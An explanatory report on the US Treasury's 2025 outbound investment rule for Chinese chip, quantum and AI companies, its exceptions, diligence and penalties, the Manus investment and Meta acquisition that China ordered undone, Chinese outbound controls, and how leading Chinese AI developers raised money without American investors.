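The chip rules cover almost every Chinese chip company. They prohibit investment in companies that make chip design software, equipment for volume chip production, or anything designed exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography. They also prohibit investment in companies that design chips above a performance level taken from the export controls, or that make logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below. Similar limits apply to memory chips, advanced packaging and supercomputers. Investment in companies that design, make or package any other integrated circuit is notifiable, however old the technology.

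Quantum technology has no notifiable tier. The rule prohibits investment in companies that develop quantum computers or make their critical components, and in some companies that work on quantum sensors and networks. One commenter asked for an exception for medical and geological uses of quantum computers, but the U.S. Treasury declined because even small advances could help China build a machine that breaks codes.

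An otherwise notifiable deal is prohibited if the company is on certain American blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List. This closes much of the gap that let Walden invest in the chip company SJSemi. The House committee wanted a full ban on investing in blacklisted companies, but the rule still doesn't cover those that do none of the activities it specifies.

### The exceptions

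Even if the start-up engages in a prohibited activity, the rule may allow the deal as an *excepted transaction*. The broadest exception covers securities publicly traded on any exchange, in any country and currency, and in some circumstances new listings. It applies even if the company is on the Entity List, although a separate ban, such as the one on Chinese military-industrial companies, may forbid the purchase. The rule also excepts shares in registered American mutual funds and index funds.

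An investor loses these exceptions by acquiring more influence than a small shareholder normally has. It can keep them while holding standard protections, such as the power to block a sale of the whole company or the right to buy enough new shares to maintain its percentage. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the Treasury clarified in December 2025 that a right to nominate directors is also compatible with passive investment, but the list of compatible rights does not include a right to appoint them.

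The final rule excepts a limited partner's commitment to a fund if it is no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use the partner's money for a prohibited or notifiable deal. The U.S. Treasury had earlier proposed either letting a passive investor supply up to half of a fund's money without any conditions or capping the excepted commitment at $1 million.

A fund can keep to that contract and still benefit from American money when it invests in AI. Suppose Americans provide $40 million of a $100 million fund in Hong Kong, and the fund wants to put $10 million into an AI company. The fund can charge the whole purchase to its other investors and spend the American money elsewhere. The Americans comply with the rule because they get no share of the AI company, but their $40 million helps pay for the fund's other investments, which leaves the other investors'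 money free for this one. How much this matters depends on whether the fund could have raised the same sum without the Americans.

The remaining exceptions are narrower:

- A US person may buy out every Chinese owner's stake in a company, as long as the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.
- An American parent may fund its foreign subsidiary's uncovered business, or maintain covered activities that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. Paying for a new covered activity is not excepted.
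- An investor may honour a binding promise of money to a fund that it made before that date.
- An employee may accept shares or share options as pay.

The exception for employees is somewhat at odds with the concern about what Americans provide besides money. An American engineer who joins a Chinese AI company and takes shares as pay probably helps it more than most investors could, yet the rule restricts neither the shares nor the job.

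### What the investor has to find out

All of this depends on facts about a private company in another country, and that company may be the only one that has them. The rule therefore generally applies only to an investor who knows the relevant facts. But an investor counts as knowing a fact if they were aware that it was highly probable, or if they would have learned it through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", so a fund can't avoid the rule by asking no questions.

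Officials judging an inquiry consider what the investor asked, whether it checked the answers against public information and commercial databases, and whether it missed warning signs, such as a founder who refuses to discuss customers. Investors can also ask the company to promise in the contract that it does none of the listed activities. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, such a promise helps show that the investor had no reason to suspect otherwise, but it is not a safe harbour.

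An investor who makes a proper inquiry and still gets the wrong answer has not broken the rule. If the investor later learns the truth, it must report the deal within 30 days. It does not have to keep monitoring the company for changes.

Many commenters wanted a list of forbidden companies, which a bank's software could check automatically. The U.S. Treasury answered that such a list would constantly be out of date, would miss companies, and would encourage them to reorganise under new names. These objections are fair, especially for start-ups, which can appear and change direction faster than an agency can publish notices. But without a list, each investor has to identify these companies separately, with less information than the government has. The Treasury estimated that this would take up to 40 hours of extra investigation per deal, plus 50 hours to prepare a notice.

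The rule is hardest to apply to a company that has not trained its model yet. This case also matters most for venture capital, because an early investor often pays for the first big training run. The rule covers a company that develops a system "trained using" more than a given amount of compute, which could mean that the threshold applies only after training. But "develop" includes design, and "knowledge" includes awareness that something will probably happen. The U.S. Department of the Treasury has said that if a company changes direction after a deal, the investment is covered from the start if the investor knew, or should have known, that the change was highly probable. A careful fund would apply the same reasoning to a planned model.

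The investor can roughly forecast training compute from the start-up's budget. Suppose the founders plan to rent 2,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and expect to get 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 8 × 10^17 operations per second. Training a single model on all of them would pass the notification threshold in about a day and a half and the prohibition threshold in just under five months. A business plan that gives the whole cluster to one model for half a year is therefore a strong sign that the investment is prohibited.

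Most early plans are less definite. The founders may not know how large their model will be, or may use most of the chips for experiments and serving customers. They can also change their plans after the money arrives. The rule would probably not have stopped a 2015 investment in 4Paradigm over a military contract that came five years later. But each new funding round is a new transaction, so an investor who wants to buy more shares has to apply the test again.

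### Foreign funds with Americans inside

The Californian fund cannot avoid the rule by setting up a company in the Cayman Islands and investing through it. The rule also applies to covered investments made indirectly, through any number of intermediaries. In addition, the fund is responsible for any *controlled foreign entity*, which is a foreign company or fund in which it holds more than half of the votes or board power, or for which it is the general partner or investment adviser.

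The American parent has to report its controlled entity's notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. Business groups found this phrase alarming, and one commenter asked the U.S. Treasury to delete "all". The Treasury kept it because otherwise a parent might take only some reasonable steps and still let the deal go ahead. It will look at whether the parent used its votes, trained staff, and wrote and tested internal controls.

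The rule does not restrict a foreign fund that no American controls, but Americans who work there as directors, officers or in other roles with executive responsibilities may not *knowingly direct* a prohibited deal. If an American on the investment committee of a Hong Kong fund votes to buy shares in a Chinese quantum computing company, she breaks the rule, although the fund doesn't. An American accountant who checks the company's books for the fund does not break it, because he has no power to decide whether the fund invests.

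The committee member can avoid liability by recusing herself from the decision, the documents and the negotiations with the company. She also avoids it if she starts negotiating but withdraws as soon as she learns that the deal would be prohibited for an American. She may direct notifiable deals without recusing herself or telling the Treasury.

Recusal protects the American more than it hinders the Chinese company. The company still gets the fund's money, and the recusal provision does not stop her from giving it advice and introductions after the deal closes. The company loses only her judgement on whether the fund should invest, which was mainly useful to the fund.

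### Notices and penalties

If the Californian fund's deal is notifiable, the fund has 30 days after closing to file a notice online. Each American investor in a round files separately. The notice includes the price, the commercial reason for the deal, the investor's resulting stake and board seats, and any options to invest more. It also lists the company's directors and managers, the known users of the company's technology, and the activities that make the deal reportable. The fund must keep the supporting documents, including pitch decks, for ten years.

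An investor that files a notice can expect an automatic acknowledgement and perhaps nothing else. The U.S. Treasury may ask questions, but it does not confirm that the investor classified the deal correctly. It had received about 100 notices by October 2026. Their contents are confidential, although officials can share them with Congress and, where national security requires it, with allied governments.

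The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $368,136 when the Treasury issued the rule, and it rises with inflation. If the fund paid $20 million for its tenth of the start-up, it could owe up to $40 million. The same maximum applies if the investment was legal but the fund failed to report it. For prohibited deals, the Treasury can also force the investor to sell. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

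An investor that reports its own violation can expect the U.S. Treasury to take that into account, but only if the report comes before officials or a third party raise the matter. The risk of waiting depends on how well the Treasury can find unreported deals. It plans to search its own records and outside data, possibly including commercial databases, which miss many private deals.

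## Manus, a start-up over which both governments claimed authority

In the spring of 2025, a few months after the rule took effect, the Treasury began asking about an unreported investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, had led the $75 million round. Manus makes an *AI agent*, a program that can carry out a long task, such as researching a market or building a website, with little supervision. The company then moved from China to Singapore and sold itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale.

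Both governments had to decide whether Manus was Chinese. The American test is based on where a company has its headquarters and who owns and runs it. Chinese officials seem to have cared more about where the technology came from.

### Benchmark's investment

Chambers and Partners' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* gives the most careful chronology. Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers wrote the early version of Manus, dates from April 2022. Xiao still held 28% of it in early 2025. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed around 2023. By May 2025 the group also had a parent company in the Cayman Islands, a common arrangement among Chinese start-ups that want to sell shares to foreign funds.

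Manus released its agent to invited users in early March 2025. Chinese state media and the local government in Wuhan praised it as the next DeepSeek, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026). Benchmark's funding round followed in April and May, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. News reports valued Manus at roughly $500 million, a figure the company never confirmed. Earlier investors included the Chinese internet company Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG (also known as HongShan, formerly Sequoia China), according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

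Other American investors publicly attacked the deal. Delian Asparouhov of the venture firm Founders Fund compared it to paying for the Russian space programme in 1972, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that the Treasury wrote to Benchmark after this criticism began, asking whether the 2025 rule covered the investment and, if not, why not.

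Benchmark had not filed a notice because several law firms had advised that it didn't need to. They reasoned that Manus was not a Chinese company and that it did not develop AI models. The rule covers only Chinese companies that do one of the listed activities, so Benchmark needed only one of those claims to be true.

### Was Manus a Chinese company?

The lawyers pointed to the Cayman parent and to staff in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Manus kept all its data outside China, on cloud servers run by Western companies.

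Under the US Treasury's 2025 rule, incorporation in the Cayman Islands does not exempt a company whose managers mainly direct it from China, and the location of its servers is irrelevant. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025) described the company's July 2025 move as one from Beijing, which suggests that its headquarters were still in China when Benchmark invested.

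Manus may also have counted as Chinese because of its ownership, since Chinese shareholders holding half of the shares would be enough. Manus has not published a list of shareholders, but at a valuation of $500 million, the whole $75 million round would have bought about 15% of the company. Most of the rest probably belonged to the founders and earlier investors, many of them Chinese.

A Chinese citizen who settles in Singapore still counts as Chinese under the American rule, unless he is also an American citizen or permanent resident. A start-up can therefore move its headquarters abroad and close its offices in China but still count as Chinese because of who owns it.

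Benchmark faced another difficulty. If most of the engineers worked for the Beijing company, that company may have incurred more than half of the group's operating costs. That could have brought the Cayman parent under the rule even if the parent was not Chinese.

### Did it develop AI?

Benchmark had a better case on this point. Its lawyers called Manus a "wrapper", a company that builds a product around models trained by other companies. Manus relied on Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and on models from Alibaba. It fine-tuned some of the models it used, training them a little further for its own purposes.

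Under the 2025 rule, software that runs on an AI model is itself an AI system, so Manus's agent was one. But merely connecting a product to Claude doesn't count as development, because it leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning might count, depending on how much it changes the model. Manus could not use the exemption for internal tools because it sold its agent to customers.

If the fine-tuning was substantial, the deal's legal status would probably have depended on training compute, because Manus's agent was a general office tool with no obvious military or police purpose. The start-up's own training runs may have been tiny, but the compute used to train the models it built on would count too. If Manus had tuned a model as large as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, Benchmark would have had to report the deal. If the total also included Claude, whose training compute Anthropic has not published, it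 might have passed the higher threshold, making the investment illegal.

A measure based on training also misses some of what a company like Manus can contribute. Semafor noted that many recent improvements have come from running a model repeatedly until it finds a good answer, and an agent company can work on this without training a model. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities". The Semafor article also argued, in Benchmark's favour, that $75 million does not buy much AI research.

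The Treasury has not published a conclusion. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), officials struggled to justify the review after Manus moved to Singapore, and the wider tests of location and control in the rule proposed in October 2026 are probably meant to prevent the same problem. But the inquiry was under way by 9 May 2025, about two months before news of the move. The rule in force depends on what the investor knew when it bought the shares, so a later move should not have helped Benchmark. The wrapper argument may have been the greater obstacle for the Treasury.

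### The move to Singapore

Manus left China abruptly. It closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan, cleared its Chinese social media accounts, dropped a planned collaboration with Alibaba's Qwen team and blocked users in China. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that it also dissolved the original Chinese company. The Internet Governance Project wrote that Manus fired all its Chinese staff except the core team, but press reports cited by Chambers and Partners said most of the staff moved to Singapore. By December 2025 the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

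The Internet Governance Project called these steps "identity engineering" and argued that their purpose was to satisfy the American rule. It says a Chinese founder who wants American money now has to take steps that include moving the headquarters abroad, earning and spending mostly outside China, refusing state investment and storing data outside China. Some of these steps would help under the 2025 rule, but moving the data would not. The steps may do more to reassure investors and politicians than to satisfy the rule.

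Manus gave another explanation for leaving, saying that it had always meant to be international and wanted to avoid foreign restrictions and keep using American models such as Claude. This is plausible because the company depended on Claude, and it would have been a reason to leave even if the Treasury had never regulated investment. The investment rule was probably one of several reasons, and nobody outside the company can say how much it mattered.

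Benchmark's deal had already closed, so Manus's relocation could not fix the firm's position. The move did matter for the next American investor, Meta.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from about $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The next day a Meta spokesperson said Manus would have "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and would stop operating in China (Fortune, 2025). Meta did not cite the 2025 rule, but its promise closely matches the rule's exception for buying out every Chinese owner.

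If the sale had stood, a team that learned its trade in Wuhan and Beijing would have ended up working for an American company. Benchmark's critics had warned of the opposite, that American money would strengthen Chinese AI. Some Chinese investors were delighted to have a new way to cash out, while some commentators accused Manus of running away.

### The Chinese order

China's Commerce Ministry responded within days, announcing on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the deal with other agencies. It said that companies had to follow Chinese law when they invested abroad, exported technology, transferred data or took part in international mergers. Officials were already assessing whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore, according to a Financial Times report cited in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*.

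In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for now. The newspaper described this as guidance rather than a formal ban. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

The decision came on 27 April from the office that reviews foreign investment for security, which sits within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency. In a single sentence, the office prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to revoke the acquisition. It gave no reasons and named no companies, and Chinese law allows no appeal. This was the first time China had used its investment security review to undo a completed deal, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

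On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, and it is not obvious why this was foreign investment in China at all. Chambers and Partners reconstructs the likely reasoning as follows:

1. Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity in China that a foreigner carries out "directly or indirectly".
2. Manus's development began in China, with Chinese engineers working for a Chinese company.
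3. The product, the technology and the core team stayed much the same when the company moved, so Manus in Singapore was a continuation of a Chinese project.
4. Meta gained control of that project by buying the Singapore company, and therefore invested in China indirectly.
5. The review covers investments that give a foreigner actual control in fields such as important information technology and key technologies.

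Most depends on the third step, and the evidence for it is thin. O'Melveny and Chambers and Partners both noticed that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a company, and inferred that officials were looking past the corporate structure. But the English version in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) uses the phrase "the Manus acquisition project", in which "project" may mean the deal. Lawyers can be confident that China claimed authority over an offshore sale, but they can't tell from one sentence how strong a company's Chinese origins have to be for it to do so.

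The policy motive, according to Chambers and Partners, was a worry that founders would use China's data and inexpensive engineers and electricity to build a product, then change the company's nationality and sell it to a large American company. Morgan Lewis added that a successful sale would have given other start-ups a template for getting around the security review.

### Why China did not use its export list

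China already had a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The list seemed a natural tool to use against Manus, which had moved its technology abroad, and officials considered it first.

The list had no entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. Morgan Lewis wrote that the most commonly cited entry, which China added in 2020, covers systems that recommend content to users. The same entry covers AI interfaces, but only those designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. To apply the list, officials would have had to show that Manus's agent fitted one of these descriptions, whereas in a security review they only had to find that the investment affected national security.

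The export rules and the investment review measures also provide different remedies. Under the export rules, officials could perhaps have penalised Manus for moving its technology without a licence, but they could not have made Meta give the company back. The review measures, in force since January 2021, allow officials to order the parties to dispose of shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment. China also explored using its merger law, according to press reports cited by O'Melveny. That would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation, and would have taken much longer.

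These are lawyers' explanations of the choice, since the NDRC gave none. They fit the law well.

### How far the unwinding has gone

An order against two companies outside China works only if they have something to lose there. Morgan Lewis listed the possible pressure points: the buyer's suppliers and revenue in China, the founders' families, and any staff, data or customers still there. A founder with no family in China who sold to a company with no business there would have much less reason to obey.

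Meta had insisted that the purchase was legal, but it obeyed. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June 2026 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to phase out the product. The founders were looking for $1 billion towards a buyback. A week later The Information reported that HSG, ZhenFund, Tencent and other early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' summary, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

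On 11 August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta. It would delete some users' data from the period of Meta's ownership, which began on 29 December 2025, and gave them until 23 August to copy it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founders.

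Manus has been a separate business from Meta since September, but the company did not disclose in its announcement that month who now owns it, what they paid or whether Meta kept a stake. Neither reported buyback plan has been officially confirmed. Some of the merger cannot be reversed, because Meta had integrated Manus's operations before the order came and Meta's engineers will remember whatever they learned.

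### The argument that the two systems feed each other

Drawing a broader conclusion from the case, Morgan Lewis argued that the American rule makes pension funds and other institutions nervous about Chinese companies. They put pressure on the venture funds that invest their money, and the funds tell start-ups to leave China. The Chinese government then claims the start-up as its own. That claim gives Washington a reason to think the start-up never really left, so Americans may still be unable to invest in it.

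Some funds' contracts may require a company to move key staff abroad or stop serving Chinese customers. Others demand that the company buy back their shares if a regulator takes action against it. Each term lowers the risk of trouble with the Treasury, but to officials in Beijing it can look like evidence of a plan to take the technology out of the country.

The argument is persuasive as a warning to investors, but some parts are much better supported than others. China did claim authority over Manus, though that is only one case. The American pressure is harder to establish. Morgan Lewis wrote that several prominent AI companies had restructured this way "over the last several years", but it did not name them, and the rule had then been in force for only sixteen months. In its summary, Manus restructured before raising dollars, whereas Benchmark invested before the move. Benchmark's money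 may still have prompted the move, as the Internet Governance Project believes, but no published contract shows this.

The last step, in which Washington treats China's claim as evidence, is a prediction, and Morgan Lewis wrote only that American regulators "may" do this. The 2025 rule would give them some basis, because it counts a company as Chinese if the Chinese government has the power to direct its management and policies. Officials could argue that a government able to reverse a company's sale has that power.

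But the power to block a sale is much narrower than the power to run a business. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effects on European markets, and nobody concluded that either company had become European. If the Treasury decided that China's power to block a sale made a company Chinese, almost any company that began in China could count as Chinese indefinitely.

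Manus may become ineligible for American money in a simpler way. If HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent did buy it back, Chinese shareholders may now own most of it, and a joint venture incorporated in China would automatically count as Chinese. The Treasury would not need to rely on the Chinese order, even though the order would have caused the change.

Manus and Meta closed their deal without clearance from Beijing, so the case does not establish Morgan Lewis's conclusion that no restructuring can fully satisfy both governments. Parties can file with the NDRC voluntarily, and a review takes 30 working days in simple cases and up to about 150 in difficult ones. Officials can also approve a deal with conditions. It is unclear whether they would approve the sale of a prominent AI company to an American buyer, and after Manus few founders will want to test this with a signed deal. Founders who want American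 money have more reason to start abroad, before they have built anything that China could claim.

### Controls on foreign money entering China

The Manus order concerned a takeover, whereas a venture fund usually buys a small stake. China's security review covers such deals only if the investor gains control or, as Morgan Lewis reads the measures, material influence over matters such as staff, finances or technology. The review might therefore apply to a fund with a board seat but probably not to a passive shareholder.

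China may have decided to restrict smaller stakes too. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan to stop leading technology companies, including top AI start-ups, from accepting American capital without government approval. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no official had confirmed the plan. The control would apply only to American money, whereas the security review applies to investors from every country. But it would be much broader than the review in another respect, because it would apply even when the investor gained no influence.

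If the plan took effect alongside the American rule, an investment in a leading Chinese AI company could be legal but reportable in Washington and still need permission in Beijing. The plan would also weaken the idea that Chinese AI companies badly need American capital and that only the Treasury can withhold it. A government that refuses the money presumably thinks that its companies can replace it, with help from Chinese state funds, or that the influence of American shareholders does more harm than their money does good. That is an inference from an unconfirmed report, and officials may approve most requests.

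### Controls on technology and people leaving China

China has done more, and more openly, to control what leaves the country. On 16 October 2026 the government published a draft that would fill the gap in its export list. It would add 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November, and the additions are still proposals.

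According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. A consumer product like Manus would probably fall outside those bans, though it might need a licence under another entry. Technology already made public in open-source releases and academic papers would be exempt. The exemption matters because leading Chinese developers have published many of their models, and export controls can't withdraw models that anyone can already download.

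Two other measures, already in force, apply to Chinese investors who put money or assets abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 34-article Regulation on Overseas Investment in June 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Part of it allows the government to investigate barriers that other countries impose on Chinese investors, and to retaliate.

The regulation also bars Chinese investors abroad from making unauthorised use of restricted technology or data, including by reassigning staff or holding training events, according to a law firm's summary quoted by Jennings (2026) in the South China Morning Post. For a company like Manus, whose most valuable asset was a small team of engineers, this rule may matter more than any limit on capital. Its effect depends partly on which technologies the export list restricts.

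The NDRC then published detailed measures on 22 October 2026, the same day the American Treasury released its own proposal. The measures replaced the NDRC's 2017 rules on 1 December. They apply to resident individuals and other organisations as well as companies, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). Investors need approval for projects in sensitive places or industries and must register most other direct investments. The NDRC handles registration for projects of $300 million or more and for all investments by companies owned by the central government, while provincial authorities handle smaller ones.

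*China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (Global Times, 2026) lists conflict zones, weapons development and cross-border water resources as examples of sensitive investments. AI is not among them, so a founder who sets up a Singapore company may only have to register. But if a Beijing start-up transferred its software to a Singapore affiliate in return for shares, the transfer could itself count as outbound investment, and registering it would alert the government long before an American buyer appeared.

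Investors must also report serious trouble abroad, including attempts by foreign governments to make them hand over technical data or sell their assets. Global Times, a state newspaper, presented the measures as protection for Chinese companies and dismissed Western claims that China was building an economic fortress. The measures can serve both purposes, because a company that asks Beijing for help against a foreign government has to tell Beijing what it owns abroad.

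None of these investment rules clearly prevents an engineer from resigning in Beijing and joining an American company in Singapore. She has made no investment and may not have signed any contract that transfers technology. To keep her, the Chinese government would have to use export controls, restrict her travel or give the kind of informal advice that the two Manus executives reportedly received.

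## How Chinese AI companies raise money without American investors

Most of Manus's rivals stayed in China, and by late 2026 the largest were raising sums far larger than Benchmark's $75 million round. Four developers of large language models show where the money came from. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, while Moonshot and DeepSeek are still private.

None of the four companies clearly shows whether China can replace American money. DeepSeek had no American investors to lose, because its founder's hedge fund paid for it. Moonshot comes closest, because it started with money from dollar venture funds.

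### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023, after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University. His early backers included HSG (the former Sequoia China), ZhenFund, Alibaba and Tencent. According to *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, Moonshot was valued at $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025, and by June 2026 it was seeking new investment at a $30 billion valuation.

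In May, Moonshot AI raised more than $2 billion from the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned phone company China Mobile and CPE, a Chinese private equity firm, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). It then sought another $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion. That round closed in July at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), a Bloomberg story whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. By October the valuation had reached $50 billion.

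These were very good terms for the founders. They gave up about a tenth of the company for $3.5 billion, which valued Moonshot at more than 100 times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June. If losing American investors had left Moonshot short of money, it would probably have had to accept a lower price.

However, Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American ones. Almost any company with such a model could find investors, so the July round is weaker evidence about unproven start-ups.

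Moonshot has also been taking apart the structure that let it accept dollars. Like Manus, it had set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands, an arrangement known as a *red-chip* structure. Foreign funds buy shares in the Cayman company and can sell them after it lists abroad. Li (2026) reported in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that tighter Chinese scrutiny of foreign capital was forcing more companies to give up the structure. Moonshot gave it up after Chinese regulators changed their requirements, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

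Moonshot's restructuring has been slow. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, expected it to finish by the end of July, which would allow the company to raise money inside China. But in mid-November the Wall Street Journal still described it as a plan. Moonshot would close the Cayman company and buy back the early investors' shares, and those investors would put the money into the main Chinese business. 凤凰网's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), a Chinese article on the Journal's report, added that investors might still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland.

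This could force out American investors whom the Treasury would have allowed to stay. The 2025 rule does not require an American fund to sell shares it bought before January 2025. But if the fund has to sell its Cayman shares and buy new ones in the Chinese company, the purchase could count as a new transaction, which the rule might prohibit. In that case the fund would lose its stake because of the two governments' rules combined.

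### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money in its first years. In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had no plans to raise any soon, and that its problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. People who doubt that investment restrictions matter have often quoted this remark.

Two years later DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round. The company was worth about 400 billion yuan after the round, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Liang was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan. Tencent put in roughly 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent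 and CATL* (2026). The online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and China's national AI investment fund also took part.

Some had speculated that a different state fund, the one that finances China's chip industry, would lead the round. Liang kept control of the company by investing 20 billion yuan himself, an amount few founders have.

DeepSeek soon set out to raise another 50 billion yuan and ended up with about 105.5 billion (nearly $16 billion). Company registration records, described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, imply a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Tencent and CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the round, or around 10 billion yuan. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed bank, each supplied about 7.7%. Citic is also preparing DeepSeek's planned listing on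 Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, so it has a second reason to want the company's value to rise.

DeepSeek had hoped to finish the round by the end of August, but some potential investors hesitated over the valuation, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026). Their hesitation doesn't seem to have lowered it. DeepSeek had asked for about 500 billion yuan, and the final valuation minus the new money was 510 billion. The company still turned away private funds that pool individuals' money, favouring governments and corporations.

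When Liang made his remarks in 2024, he was describing a small laboratory with a rich parent. By 2026, building models had become much more expensive. DeepSeek also needed to keep its staff, which is easier when outside investors have put a price on employees' shares. Money did become a constraint on DeepSeek, but Chinese investors could remove it within months, which they could not do for the constraint on chips.

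### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University and relied on government money from early on. According to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*, a 2025 article first published by Nikkei Asia, its shareholders before it listed included Alibaba and funds backed by the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round in 2024. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that it helped to modernise the Chinese military.

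Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January, and each raised more than $500 million. MiniMax already had Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, agreed in advance to buy shares in its offering. The American rule does not apply to Gulf funds unless Americans control them or direct their deals.

Their market values have since diverged. In mid-June Zhipu was worth $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion. By early September Zhipu had fallen about 30%, to $66 billion. A listing raises money quickly and lets a company sell more shares later, but the share price can change a great deal between sales.

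The main investors that the four companies or news reports have named are as follows.

| | State bodies and state-backed companies | Private Chinese companies | Investment firms | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Beijing and Shanghai city funds | Alibaba | | Prosperity7 |
| MiniMax | | Alibaba, Tencent | | Abu Dhabi Investment Authority |
| Moonshot | China Mobile | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | HSG, ZhenFund, IDG Capital, CPE | |
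| DeepSeek | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities | Tencent, CATL, JD.com, NetEase, Meituan, Xiaohongshu | Monolith, IDG Capital, Boyu, Gaorong, Legend Capital | |

The table lists no American venture firms, but some of the money may be American. HSG has raised dollars from American institutions, and other firms in the fourth column may have too. Neither registration records nor Crunchbase shows a fund's limited partners. DeepSeek's investors invested through a partnership registered in Hangzhou, which suggests most of them used yuan funds.

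### Buying shares at a listing

Under the 2025 rule, which is still in force, Americans can generally buy a Chinese AI company's shares once they trade on an exchange. It was less clear whether they could buy shares in the offering itself, which investors sign up for before trading starts. The Treasury answered that question on 23 December 2025, two weeks before Zhipu and MiniMax listed.

An American may agree to buy shares before the listing, as long as they are publicly traded when the buyer acquires them. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) infers from this that Americans can be *cornerstone investors*, who promise in advance to buy a fixed amount of an offering. The Treasury did not say so explicitly. The exception might not apply if the buyer receives the shares shortly before trading opens.

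The guidance also settled some related points:

- If a listed company issues more shares of the same class, Americans can buy those too.
- An American can buy a bond that converts only into listed shares, but has to check the rule again before converting it.
- A bank can organise a listing without making a covered transaction, provided it does not acquire a stake in the company as part of that work.
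- A right to nominate directors no longer rules out a purchase if similar shareholders generally have it, as anyone with 1% of a mainland Chinese company's shares does.

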